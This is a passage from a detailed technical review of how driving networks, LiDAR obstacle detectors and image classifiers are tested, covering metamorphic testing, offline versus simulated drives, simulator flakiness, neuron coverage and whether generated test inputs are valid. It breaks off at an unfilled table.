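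DeepRoad generates its weather scenes with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It uses a version called UNIT, which learns from separate collections of sunny and snowy pictures and does not need pictures of the same road in both kinds of weather. An encoder turns a sunny picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and a generator trained on snowy scenes turns those numbers into a snowy picture. Training also penalises the system if a picture converted from sunny to snowy and back differs from the original, which should make it less likely to move the road.

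The snowy and rainy scenes came from only two YouTube videos, with 1,000 frames taken from each. The generator therefore learned what snow looked like on one drive. A network might steer better or worse in snow on a different road or filmed with a different camera.

DeepRoad's relation is closer to the ideal than DeepTest's. DeepRoad compares the network's outputs for the original and altered pictures without using labels, and reports a violation if they differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. Zhang and colleagues used it to test three networks from the Udacity project.

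| Weather | Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The choice of tolerance matters much less for Autumn than for the other two. In rain, its count is the same at every tolerance, so whenever its angle changed by more than 10 degrees, it changed by more than 40. That looks like a complete breakdown with a single cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it does not use earlier frames the way Chauffeur does. Another possibility is that the test is partly at fault. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement between successive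 frames, but DeepRoad converts each frame separately. If the generated rain or snow changes at random from one frame to the next, it creates movement that no real camera would record.

There is little evidence that the generated pictures are realistic. Zhang and colleagues print them beside real ones and judge them to be similar, but they did not ask independent raters. Human ratings in the DiffGAN study showed that generated pictures do not always pass such a check. For a steering test, raters would also have to check that the road had kept its shape, since a picture can look natural and still show a different bend.

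### Stray points in Apollo's LiDAR data

All of these tests used contest entries and camera pictures. In an experiment published in 2019, two researchers tested software that ran in real cars. They examined how Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, finds obstacles in LiDAR data. Each LiDAR scan, or frame, is a cloud of more than 100,000 points, each marking where a laser pulse bounced off something.

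According to Apollo's documentation, *3D Obstacle Perception*, a filter first uses a detailed map to find the drivable area, which includes road surfaces and junctions, and removes the points that belong to background objects outside it. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and another step draws a box around each one.

The metamorphic relation follows from this description. Let O be the set of obstacles Apollo finds in a frame, and O′ the set it finds after the tester scatters a few extra points outside the drivable area. Then O must be a subset of O′. For example, a little dust beside the road should not make Apollo miss a pedestrian on the road. This relation is much firmer than any of those for steering, because it rests on what Baidu designed the filter to do and requires no judgement about how far an angle may change.

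The researchers took frames from demonstration data that Baidu's engineers had recorded in September 2017. For each number of added points, they picked 1,000 frames at random and ran Apollo on each frame with and without the extra points.

| Points added | Frame pairs | Pairs with fewer obstacles afterwards | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 | 12.1% |
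| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

Even 1,000 points are less than one per cent of a frame. Cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unidentified obstacles all disappeared in some frames. Adding ten points made a pedestrian disappear in one frame, and adding 1,000 points made three cars disappear in another.

For convenience, the researchers compared only the number of obstacles and reported a violation if O had more members than O′. A set cannot be a subset of a smaller one, so every such case violates the relation. But the check misses cases in which one obstacle disappears and another appears. If Apollo finds a car and a pedestrian in the original frame, and the same car and a non-existent cyclist in the altered one, both counts are two and the check misses the violation. The true violation rates may be higher as a result.

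A violation can occur without Apollo missing an obstacle, because the count also falls if the software draws one box around two neighbouring cars that it had previously separated. The experiment left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might compensate for one missed in a single frame. Some detectors give different results when run twice on identical data, and the experiment had no setting with zero added points to measure this. Such random variation might explain part of the 2.7 per cent violation rate, but it cannot explain the twelvefold rise as more points were added.

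The researchers reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Nine days later, the Apollo team acknowledged that "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the model on altered data. This suggestion implies that the fault is in the network, but the extra points would never have reached the network if the filter had removed everything outside the drivable area. The cause may therefore be ordinary code that a programmer could correct, in which case retraining might reduce the errors but would not remove their cause.

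### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, eight days after the report to Baidu, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried the same type of LiDAR sensor as the one in the Apollo experiment, but Uber had developed its own driving software, and the official investigation describes a different failure.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and tracked her until the end. The software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed its braking system to handle,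 and in such situations the design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The operator was looking down at her phone and raised her eyes only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the collision. It listed several contributing factors:

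- Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacent, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture
- the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department

Nothing in these findings suggests that stray LiDAR points hid the pedestrian. The software detected an obstacle in the right place but misclassified it and incorrectly predicted its path, so a test that only counts obstacles would not have exposed this failure.

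### Later tests of LiDAR detectors

*LiRTest* (2022) applied DeepTest's methods to LiDAR. It made geometric changes to point clouds, added simulated weather, and checked the results with a metamorphic relation. Randomly scattered points are a crude imitation of dust or spray in the air. For more realism, Zheng, Liu and colleagues scanned real water mist and smoke, whose points form clumps instead of spreading evenly.

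In *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2025), Pham, Yang and Yang used manufacturers' stated sensor errors to make realistic changes to laser data. The stated errors for three popular sensors range from 2 to 10 centimetres, so a detector should find the same obstacles if every point moves by no more than 2 centimetres. Their program, SORBET, tested this on 3,769 frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving data with labelled obstacles. In another test, SORBET removed 60 per cent of the points on every labelled obstacle to imitate a change of colour from white to black, since dark surfaces reflect less laser light.

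| Detector | Obstacles found in the original data | Largest change after shifts of up to 2 cm | Reduction after removing 60% of obstacle points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 13,296 | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| VoxelRCNN | 11,908 | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| TED | 13,064 | 3.1% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 9,777 | 6.8% | 20.1% |

The data contain nearly 20,000 labelled obstacles, so the detectors missed between a third and a half of them before SORBET changed anything. Removing points is also a harsher test than moving them because it leaves the detector with less information, so some loss is to be expected. The 60 per cent figure is uncertain too. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024), the researchers wrote that they could not find actual percentages for each colour and material, and relied on assumptions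 drawn from one earlier experiment.

The shifts of 2 centimetres are easier to defend, but the counting method exaggerates their effect. An obstacle normally counts as detected only if the detector's box and the labelled box overlap enough. The overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, and for cars it must reach 0.7. If the detector's box is 4 metres long and matches the labelled box except that it sits 70 centimetres too far forward, the overlap is 3.3/4.7 ≈ 0.702 and the car counts as detected. At 72 centimetres, the overlap is 3.28/4.72 ≈ 0.695 and the car counts as missed, although the detector still reports a car there. The average overlap in the original data was at most 0.8, so many boxes must have been near the limit.

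That does not explain all of the results. Small shifts of the points typically moved the detected obstacles five to eight times as far, and in the worst case an obstacle moved by 2.3 metres. Pham and colleagues ran every detector five times on each input and averaged the results, a precaution missing from the Apollo experiment. They did this after finding that PointRCNN's output could differ by up to seven obstacles between runs on identical data.

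They also tried Baidu's suggested remedy by retraining three of the detectors, though not Apollo's, on a mixture of original and altered frames. Training on small shifts made the detectors steadier and hardly affected their results on the original data. Training on obstacles with missing points helped the detectors find such obstacles, but they found 4.4 to 5.1 per cent fewer obstacles in the original data.

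A detector can also identify obstacles correctly but too late. *ADPerf Investigating and Testing Performance in Autonomous Driving Systems* modifies point clouds so that Apollo takes longer to process them, which delays when obstacles become available to the rest of the system. The metamorphic relation concerns processing time rather than the obstacles detected, so a tester who compared only the lists of obstacles would miss the delay.

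Pham and colleagues tested how some of the errors affected the next part of Apollo, which predicts where other cars will go. In a simulation with two cars driving side by side, they shifted the other car's reported position by amounts taken from their detection results. On average, the predicted path changed by less than 0.3 metres. Some of the largest changes made Apollo's car stop briefly for no reason, but it then continued on its original route.

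## Testing a driving network on recorded images or in a simulated drive

Pham and colleagues had to simulate a drive to learn that the position errors usually mattered little. DeepTest and DeepRoad don't simulate a drive. They use offline testing, which scores a steering network on recorded images, so its output for one image has no effect on the next image. In closed-loop testing, which many researchers call online testing, the network steers a simulated or real car, and its steering changes what the camera records next.

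### How an error and a driving failure can come apart

Take a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, travelling along a straight road at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second). If its front wheels point δ degrees away from the correct angle, then after t seconds the car has moved sideways by about

y ≈ v² · tan(δ) · t² / (2L),

where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. Suppose the network steers one degree too far to the right on every picture. The car is 0.22 metres off its line after one second, 0.87 metres after two and 1.95 metres after three. An offline test that tolerates errors of 2.5 degrees would pass every one of these pictures.

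Now suppose the network is wrong by 15 degrees on a single picture, and the camera takes 20 pictures a second. DeepTest would report this error for Chauffeur at λ = 5. But the car holds the wrong angle for only a twentieth of a second. It moves less than a centimetre sideways in that time and ends up pointing 2.3 degrees off course. If the network then steers 1.5 degrees the other way for half a second, the car is parallel to the road again, about 9 centimetres from its original line. (Real wheels could not turn 15 degrees that quickly, so the true shift would be smaller still.)

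In both cases the outcome depends on what the network does once the car is out of position. A recording of a careful human driver contains few images taken from such positions.

### Fifty drives, each tested twice

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. They used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and two of the Udacity networks, Autumn and Chauffeur. Both networks were trained on real video, so the researchers first checked whether they were less accurate on simulated images. They matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of real video with similar steering. Autumn's mean error on the simulated images was within 2.5 degrees of its error on the real ones in 96.7 per cent of the pairs. The same was true of Chauffeur in only 68.5 per cent of the pairs, and in all the others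 it did worse on the simulated images.

They then generated 50 random scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather, and used each one twice. For the offline test, PreScan's autopilot drove the car and recorded the pictures with the steering angles θⱼ. The network predicted an angle θ̂ⱼ for each picture, and the researchers calculated the mean absolute error over the whole drive:

MAE = (1/n) Σⱼ |θⱼ − θ̂ⱼ|.

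They accepted a mean error below 2.5 degrees, or 0.1 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, and they recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. They accepted distances below about one metre, or 0.7 on a scale where 1 stands for 1.5 metres or more.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, repeated the comparison with 90 scenarios and added a third network, Komanda.

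| Year | Network | Both acceptable | Only the closed-loop result unacceptable | Both unacceptable | Only the offline result unacceptable | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Autumn | 4 | 22 | 24 | 0 | 44% |
| 2019 | Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 24 | 0 | 34% |
| 2021 | Autumn | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 | 46% |
| 2021 | Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 | 63% |
| 2021 | Komanda | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 | 60% |

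Offline testing missed 39 of the 87 unacceptable drives in 2019 and 150 of 224 in 2021. In one missed drive, the network's error was below one degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors adding up over the drive, which offline testing cannot show.

Large offline errors, however, almost always came with a serious departure from the lane. The two exceptions were close to the limits, with mean errors of 0.104 and 0.109 and departures of 0.667 and 0.695. The researchers found that in both cases the road had ended before the car could drift further.

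The networks failed most of the drives, which weakens this second finding. Autumn failed 46 of its 50 drives in 2019. Even if its offline errors had been unrelated to its driving, there would have been a 6 per cent chance of all 24 large errors falling among those 46 drives. For Chauffeur the chance was about 0.1 per cent, so the relation is hard to dismiss. In 2021, chance alone would have produced about six exceptions for Autumn, three for Chauffeur and four for Komanda. The actual numbers were one, none and one. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.5 for all three networks.

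The finding also concerns errors averaged over a whole drive. A single 15-degree error adds only 0.03 degrees to the average over 500 pictures, so brief, harmless errors could hardly appear in the "only offline" column. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore did not show that every large error on a single picture, the kind DeepTest reports, leads to a driving failure.

The offline limit of 2.5 degrees may also have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues justified it as the error that takes a car one metre off its line in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, using 2.7 seconds as a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. This treats the error as a fixed change in the car's direction, which over the 22.5 metres travelled gives 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or 0.98 metres. But if the front wheels stay 2.5 degrees off, the car keeps turning, and the one in the earlier example ends up almost 4 metres to the side. An error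 of about 0.6 degrees would be enough to move it one metre. They report that many disagreements remained when they halved the limit to 1.25 degrees, but that is still about twice as large. They also could not confirm what unit the Udacity angles were in, and followed DeepTest's reading of them.

A simulated drive took up to half an hour, so knowing in advance when an offline test is sufficient would save time. Ul Haq and colleagues ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and searched the results for rules that predict from the road, weather and traffic whether offline and closed-loop results will agree. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71 per cent accuracy. The most reliable rule they found predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads, where its offline and closed-loop results differed about 95 per cent of the time.

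### A replication with a small physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, raised two objections to the 2019 comparison. When a network drifts, it receives images that the autopilot never received, so the autopilot's angles are poor labels for them. Averaging over the whole drive also dilutes the errors just before a failure. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.5 degrees for twelve seconds and by 8 degrees for the next three, and then leaves the road. Its mean error is 2 degrees, which is within the limit, although its error in the last three seconds is far above it.

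The researchers trained their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a remote-controlled car and its simulated copy. The real car ran at up to 5 km/h on an 11-metre track printed on a mat. To make the cars fail, the researchers corrupted the camera pictures during the drive with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. They then took the 63 pictures from the three seconds before the car left the road and labelled each with the steering angle of the most similar training picture. Each network had 18 failing sequences and 18 safe ones on each car.

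| Car | Network | Failures preceded by a large offline error | Failures missed offline | Safe sequences with a large offline error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Autumn | 16 | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Simulated | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Physical | Autumn | 16 | 2 | 4 | 83% |
| Physical | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 5 | 86% |

(The paper's own table prints 16 and 2 for Chauffeur on the physical car, but its column totals and the text give 18 and 0.)

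Offline testing missed only two simulated failures in all with the three-second window, but when the researchers averaged over the whole drive, it missed 11 of Autumn's 18 and 9 of Chauffeur's. This is good evidence that averaging accounts for much of the disagreement Ul Haq and colleagues found, but weaker evidence that offline tests can replace simulated drives. The researchers could choose the right three seconds only because they had already seen the car leave the road, which a tester with only recorded images can't do. Corrupting the images also tends to cause large, sudden errors, whereas many of Ul Haq's drives failed in scenes with no artificial corruption. The safe sequences also had limited variety, since all 18 for each network and car came from a single lap.

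The physical car also produced large offline errors during safe driving, which the earlier studies had almost never seen. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's four cases. In one, the human driver had corrected the car's course after taking a bend too fast, while the network steered almost straight ahead. In another, the network began to turn left a few frames before the human did. The network drove safely but differently from the person whose steering served as the label. A metamorphic relation that compares the network with itself, as DeepRoad's does, would avoid this kind of false positive.

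The same group had already compared the physical car with its simulated copy in *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021). They tested three networks and found no statistical difference between the steering angles in the two settings, but the cars took different paths. They also tested 642 drives with altered pictures. Corruptions such as blur caused more failures on the physical car, and more serious ones. Adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to mislead a network, caused more failures in the simulator. These differences appeared even though the researchers had matched the simulator's camera to the real one. The physical car could not measure its position on the track, so the researchers used another network to estimate it from the camera pictures. Errors in that estimate may explain some of the difference in the paths.

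### When the simulator is wrong

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, explain that a simulator creates false confidence if driving in it is easier than in reality, and false alarms if it is harder, leading engineers to investigate failures that the simulator caused. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 76 per cent of these tried to reduce it. Only 61 measured more than one relevant aspect, such as sensor data, the system's behaviour, the vehicle's movement and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not show that a more realistic simulator gives more accurate test results.

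A tester can look for simulator errors with a differential test that runs the same driving network on the same road in several simulators. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping network drove the car to the end of the road in all three simulators, but its driving counted as a failure in Donkey and BeamNG and as a pass in Udacity's simulator. At least one of these results must be incorrect for a real car.

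*Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes testing a driving network in two general-purpose simulators, which it calls digital siblings, and combining the results, giving priority to failures that occur in both. The combined results predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulation built to copy one particular car, better than either simulator alone. However, Stocco and colleagues had found that even a faithful simulation can differ from the physical car.

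Accepting only the failures that both simulators report reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator wrongly reports a failure in 20 per cent of safe scenarios and misses 20 per cent of real failures, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to report a failure cuts the false alarms to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, but raises the misses to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent. Accepting a failure from either simulator gives 36 per cent false alarms and 4 per cent misses. If the simulators share a flaw, such as an unrealistic model of tyre grip, combining them helps less.

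### Drives that end differently each time

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that runs in CARLA, a popular open-source simulator, varied significantly even though they began in the same state and went through the same events. According to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues later found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the result could change from run to run. The causes included bugs in the simulator and its rendering engine.

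Other set-ups have much lower rates of flaky tests. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1 to 5 per cent of tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. They left those tests out of their dataset, which is reasonable when the aim is clean training data. But doing so may remove some of the most informative tests, because a car that only just stays in its lane is more likely than others to give mixed results.

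Flakiness is a particular problem for metamorphic tests because they compare two runs. Suppose a car leaves its lane in 20 per cent of runs of one scenario, and rain has no effect on this rate. A tester who compares one dry run with one wet run would still see different verdicts 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. To avoid such false alarms, the tester can repeat the unchanged scenario several times and report a violation only if the change produces a clearly larger difference than the repeats show, but this multiplies the running time of every test.

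### Metamorphic tests of whole drives and of robots

With recorded images, a tester can compare the network's output for each image with its output for an altered copy. In a closed-loop simulation, this comparison soon becomes impossible, because once the steering differs between the original and altered drives, the cars are in different places and their cameras record different images. The metamorphic relation therefore has to cover the whole drive, for example the car's speed or whether it avoids an obstacle.

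*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses eleven metamorphic relations in a simulator. Some are directional and require the car to slow down when day changes to night, sun changes to rain, or the tester adds a vehicle in front of it. Others are invariance relations for a car avoiding an obstacle. The car's steering should not change much if the obstacle moves at a different speed or other road users appear.

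These relations describe sensible driving in most situations, but not all. A car already moving slowly in traffic has no reason to slow down at nightfall. If a new cyclist appears in the gap a car was about to use, the car should steer differently, and a car that keeps the same steering, as the relation requires, could hit the cyclist. A tester would have to exclude such cases or inspect the violations.

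*AutoMT* (2025) has a firmer basis for its relations because it uses language models to derive them from traffic rules. Three experts in metamorphic testing rated each relation's match to its rule on a five-point scale. The researchers also ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. But AutoMT makes each follow-up test from an existing one with computer-vision tools, so it is closer to DeepTest than to a simulated drive.

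*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Such a model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces the robot's movements. These robots have an oracle problem because a tester would otherwise need a separate check for every instruction. A natural invariance test would be to reword the instruction and check that the robot still completes the same task. Strictly comparing the arm's path as well as the cup's final position would produce false positives, since many paths are acceptable, but checking only the final position would pass a robot that knocked over a glass on the way.

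Identical tests can end differently for robots, as they can for cars. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a small wheeled robot controlled by a neural network. Its test results can vary because of rounding in the physics calculations, differences in the network's response time, and delays in messages between the robot's programs. A robot that succeeds with one wording of an instruction and fails with another may therefore have failed by chance, and the tester has to repeat both instructions to find out.

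## Whether generated tests are realistic and neuron coverage is useful

Repeating a test can show that a failure isn't due to chance, but even a failure that recurs every time is worthless if the input makes no sense. DeepXplore, DeepTest and their successors generate thousands of inputs. Software engineers disagree about whether a search for failures should also try to raise neuron coverage, and about how many of the generated inputs a network should be able to handle.

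### The analogy with code coverage

Low code coverage shows a gap in the tests, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never executes. Pei and colleagues considered an inactive neuron a similar gap. With an activation threshold of 0.75, even the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks.

A network computes the output of every neuron for every input, so no neuron goes unexecuted. A low output can matter as much as a high one, since the absence of a feature is also evidence about a picture. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold a neuron's output must exceed to count as covered. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of small sets of ordinary images in eight networks. The average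 was 85.6 per cent at a threshold of 0, 22.8 per cent at 0.2 and 1.2 per cent at 0.75.

They also question whether full coverage is worth achieving. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both activates both neurons, so a picture with a stop sign and no vehicle adds no coverage. Real neurons are less specialised than this. Harel-Canada and colleagues reproduce a visualisation of one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

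### Tests built to raise coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea directly by adding a term that rewards coverage to two standard adversarial attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change to the input that causes an error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the largest error within a fixed limit on the change. The added term penalises layers in which a few neurons are very active and the rest are barely active, and a weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

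They produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each from handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Udacity driving pictures. For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and three qualities of a test suite. They counted a correlation above 0.7 as strong.

| Quality | How they measured it | Strong correlations in coverage's favour | Correlations against coverage, of any strength |
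|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Share of images that the network got wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two automatic scores of image quality | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but their figures suggest that coverage is an unreliable guide to defects rather than a consistently harmful one. When they averaged the correlations between coverage and detected defects over the networks, seven of the eight averages were within 0.1 of zero. One photograph network, ResNet56, had a moderate positive correlation in five of eight settings.

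The attacks became less successful as the reward for coverage grew. On average they caused errors on 65 per cent of images with λ = 0, 53 per cent with λ = 1 and 35 per cent with λ = 100,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a search with two goals makes less progress on each. But any generator that rewards coverage has the same drawback, and would need some other benefit to justify the reward.

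The evidence on naturalness is somewhat stronger. One of the two scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far the statistics of the altered images are from those of the originals. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that raising coverage "invariably" increases this distance, but 8 of the 32 correlations in their table are negative, none stronger than −0.31. They also ran the original DeepXplore and DeepTest programs and found that many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their steering labels.

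The output bias has a simple cause. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search can raise coverage by pushing every image towards those classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until coverage had risen by about 40 per cent. The network then labelled 45 per cent of them "8", the digit whose ordinary images tend to activate the most neurons. (The paper gives this set a balance score of 0.26, where 1 means that all ten classes are equally common. By its own formula, a set with 45 per cent of its predictions in one class can't score below 0.30.)

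### Finer measures of coverage

Other researchers had already proposed finer measures than a single threshold. One criterion in DeepGauge, a set from 2018, divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and measures how many of them the test inputs cover. Suppose a neuron's outputs range from 0 to 10 and k = 5. Test inputs that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of the five sections. An output of 12 covers none of them but counts towards a separate criterion, neuron boundary coverage, which measures coverage outside the training range.

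Boundary coverage is hard to raise with ordinary images. *DeepHunter* (2018) describes a program that alters images to increase such measures. In its experiments, the starting images covered only 0.7 per cent of one network's boundary regions, and the search raised this to 10.3 per cent. An unusual neuron output may come from a rare but sensible image or from one that no longer makes sense, and boundary coverage counts both equally.

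Later criteria count the neurons that matter most to the decision, as Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) do in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, or measure how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data. Neural coverage, from 2023, drops thresholds and measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that this is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original two inputs.

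Ignoring any input that would lower the neural coverage score, as its inventors do, avoids such drops but makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, all four inputs count and the result is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the result is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4 per cent below the highest. The last layer also contributed over 89 per cent of the total in every network they examined, so the score reflects little of what happens in the other layers.

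Their broader objection applies to every criterion. A suite of only rare cases may expose many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour, so coverage and fault detection need not rise together. They recommend judging criteria by how well the resulting tests expose real or planted faults, as testers do for ordinary programs. They also note that nobody has yet built a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

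### Coverage after 2025

The link between structural coverage and the goals of testing remains unproven. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still listed it as an open challenge. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) used metamorphic testing to examine coverage measures in settings without an oracle. Some measures were useful indicators of how comprehensive a test set was in a correlation analysis, but they were not robust enough in a second analysis, which checked whether they stayed constant when they should.

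*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) gives a more practical reason to doubt that the choice of criterion matters much. It compared seven criteria on four image datasets, retraining each network on the failures the search found. All seven led to similar improvements, but the fastest search took about 128 minutes on average, while the one guided by DeepGauge's k sections took more than two days. One would expect similar improvements if they came mostly from the altered images rather than the coverage measure. A search with no coverage guidance would be the right control for testing this.

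### What counts as a valid input

An altered picture can go wrong by becoming one that no camera could produce, such as a road scene that has turned white, or by becoming a realistic picture of something else, such as a 6 that becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured separately whether generated inputs are valid and whether they keep their original label. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if that label differs from the original. A heavily edited photograph of a dog can therefore be unrealistic but still valid, as long as people can recognise the dog.

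The researchers compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. The researchers modified DeepXplore to test one network instead of several. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative networks to produce new images. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves the curves' control points. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers, and all except DeepJanus also produced 20 each for ImageNet. Every image was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza.

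The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people labelled each image, and the researchers discarded images if the two disagreed about their validity. The last column below is the product of the two measured shares, which gives an estimate of how many of the reported errors were real.

| Images | Generator | Valid | Valid images that kept their label | Real errors (estimate) |
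|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
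| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changed labels were the more serious problem for digits and house numbers. Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but fewer than one in ten of the valid ones still showed a 5. The search rewards any image that the network under test no longer classifies as a 5, and a generative network can easily satisfy it by producing a different digit. Changing pixels was generally safer, but Riccio and Tonella consider these changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because cameras rarely produce them.

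These rates are probably too favourable. The two assessors disagreed on about a quarter of the house numbers, and an image that two people judge differently is a poor test of a classifier. They agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet pictures, and judged 6 of those 10 valid. The ImageNet samples are also very small, and results for fives and pizzas may not hold for other classes.

### Filters that reject unfamiliar images

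Human checks are slow, so researchers have built automatic filters. A distribution-aware filter accepts an image only if it resembles the training data. Riccio and Tonella tested two such filters, DAIV and SelfOracle, both of which use a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: one compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other reconstructs the image from that list. After training on ordinary images, the pair reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the filter rejects images with a large reconstruction error.

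The two filters set the limit differently. DAIV needs a set of images that clearly don't belong, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and chooses the limit that best separates these from the training images. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors on the training images, and the tester decides what share of those images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 per cent.

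They report that the filters agreed with people 78 per cent of the time on average across the datasets, and call this a good match. The totals from their detailed results are less favourable.

| Filter | Invalid images rejected | Invalid images accepted | Valid images rejected | Valid images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
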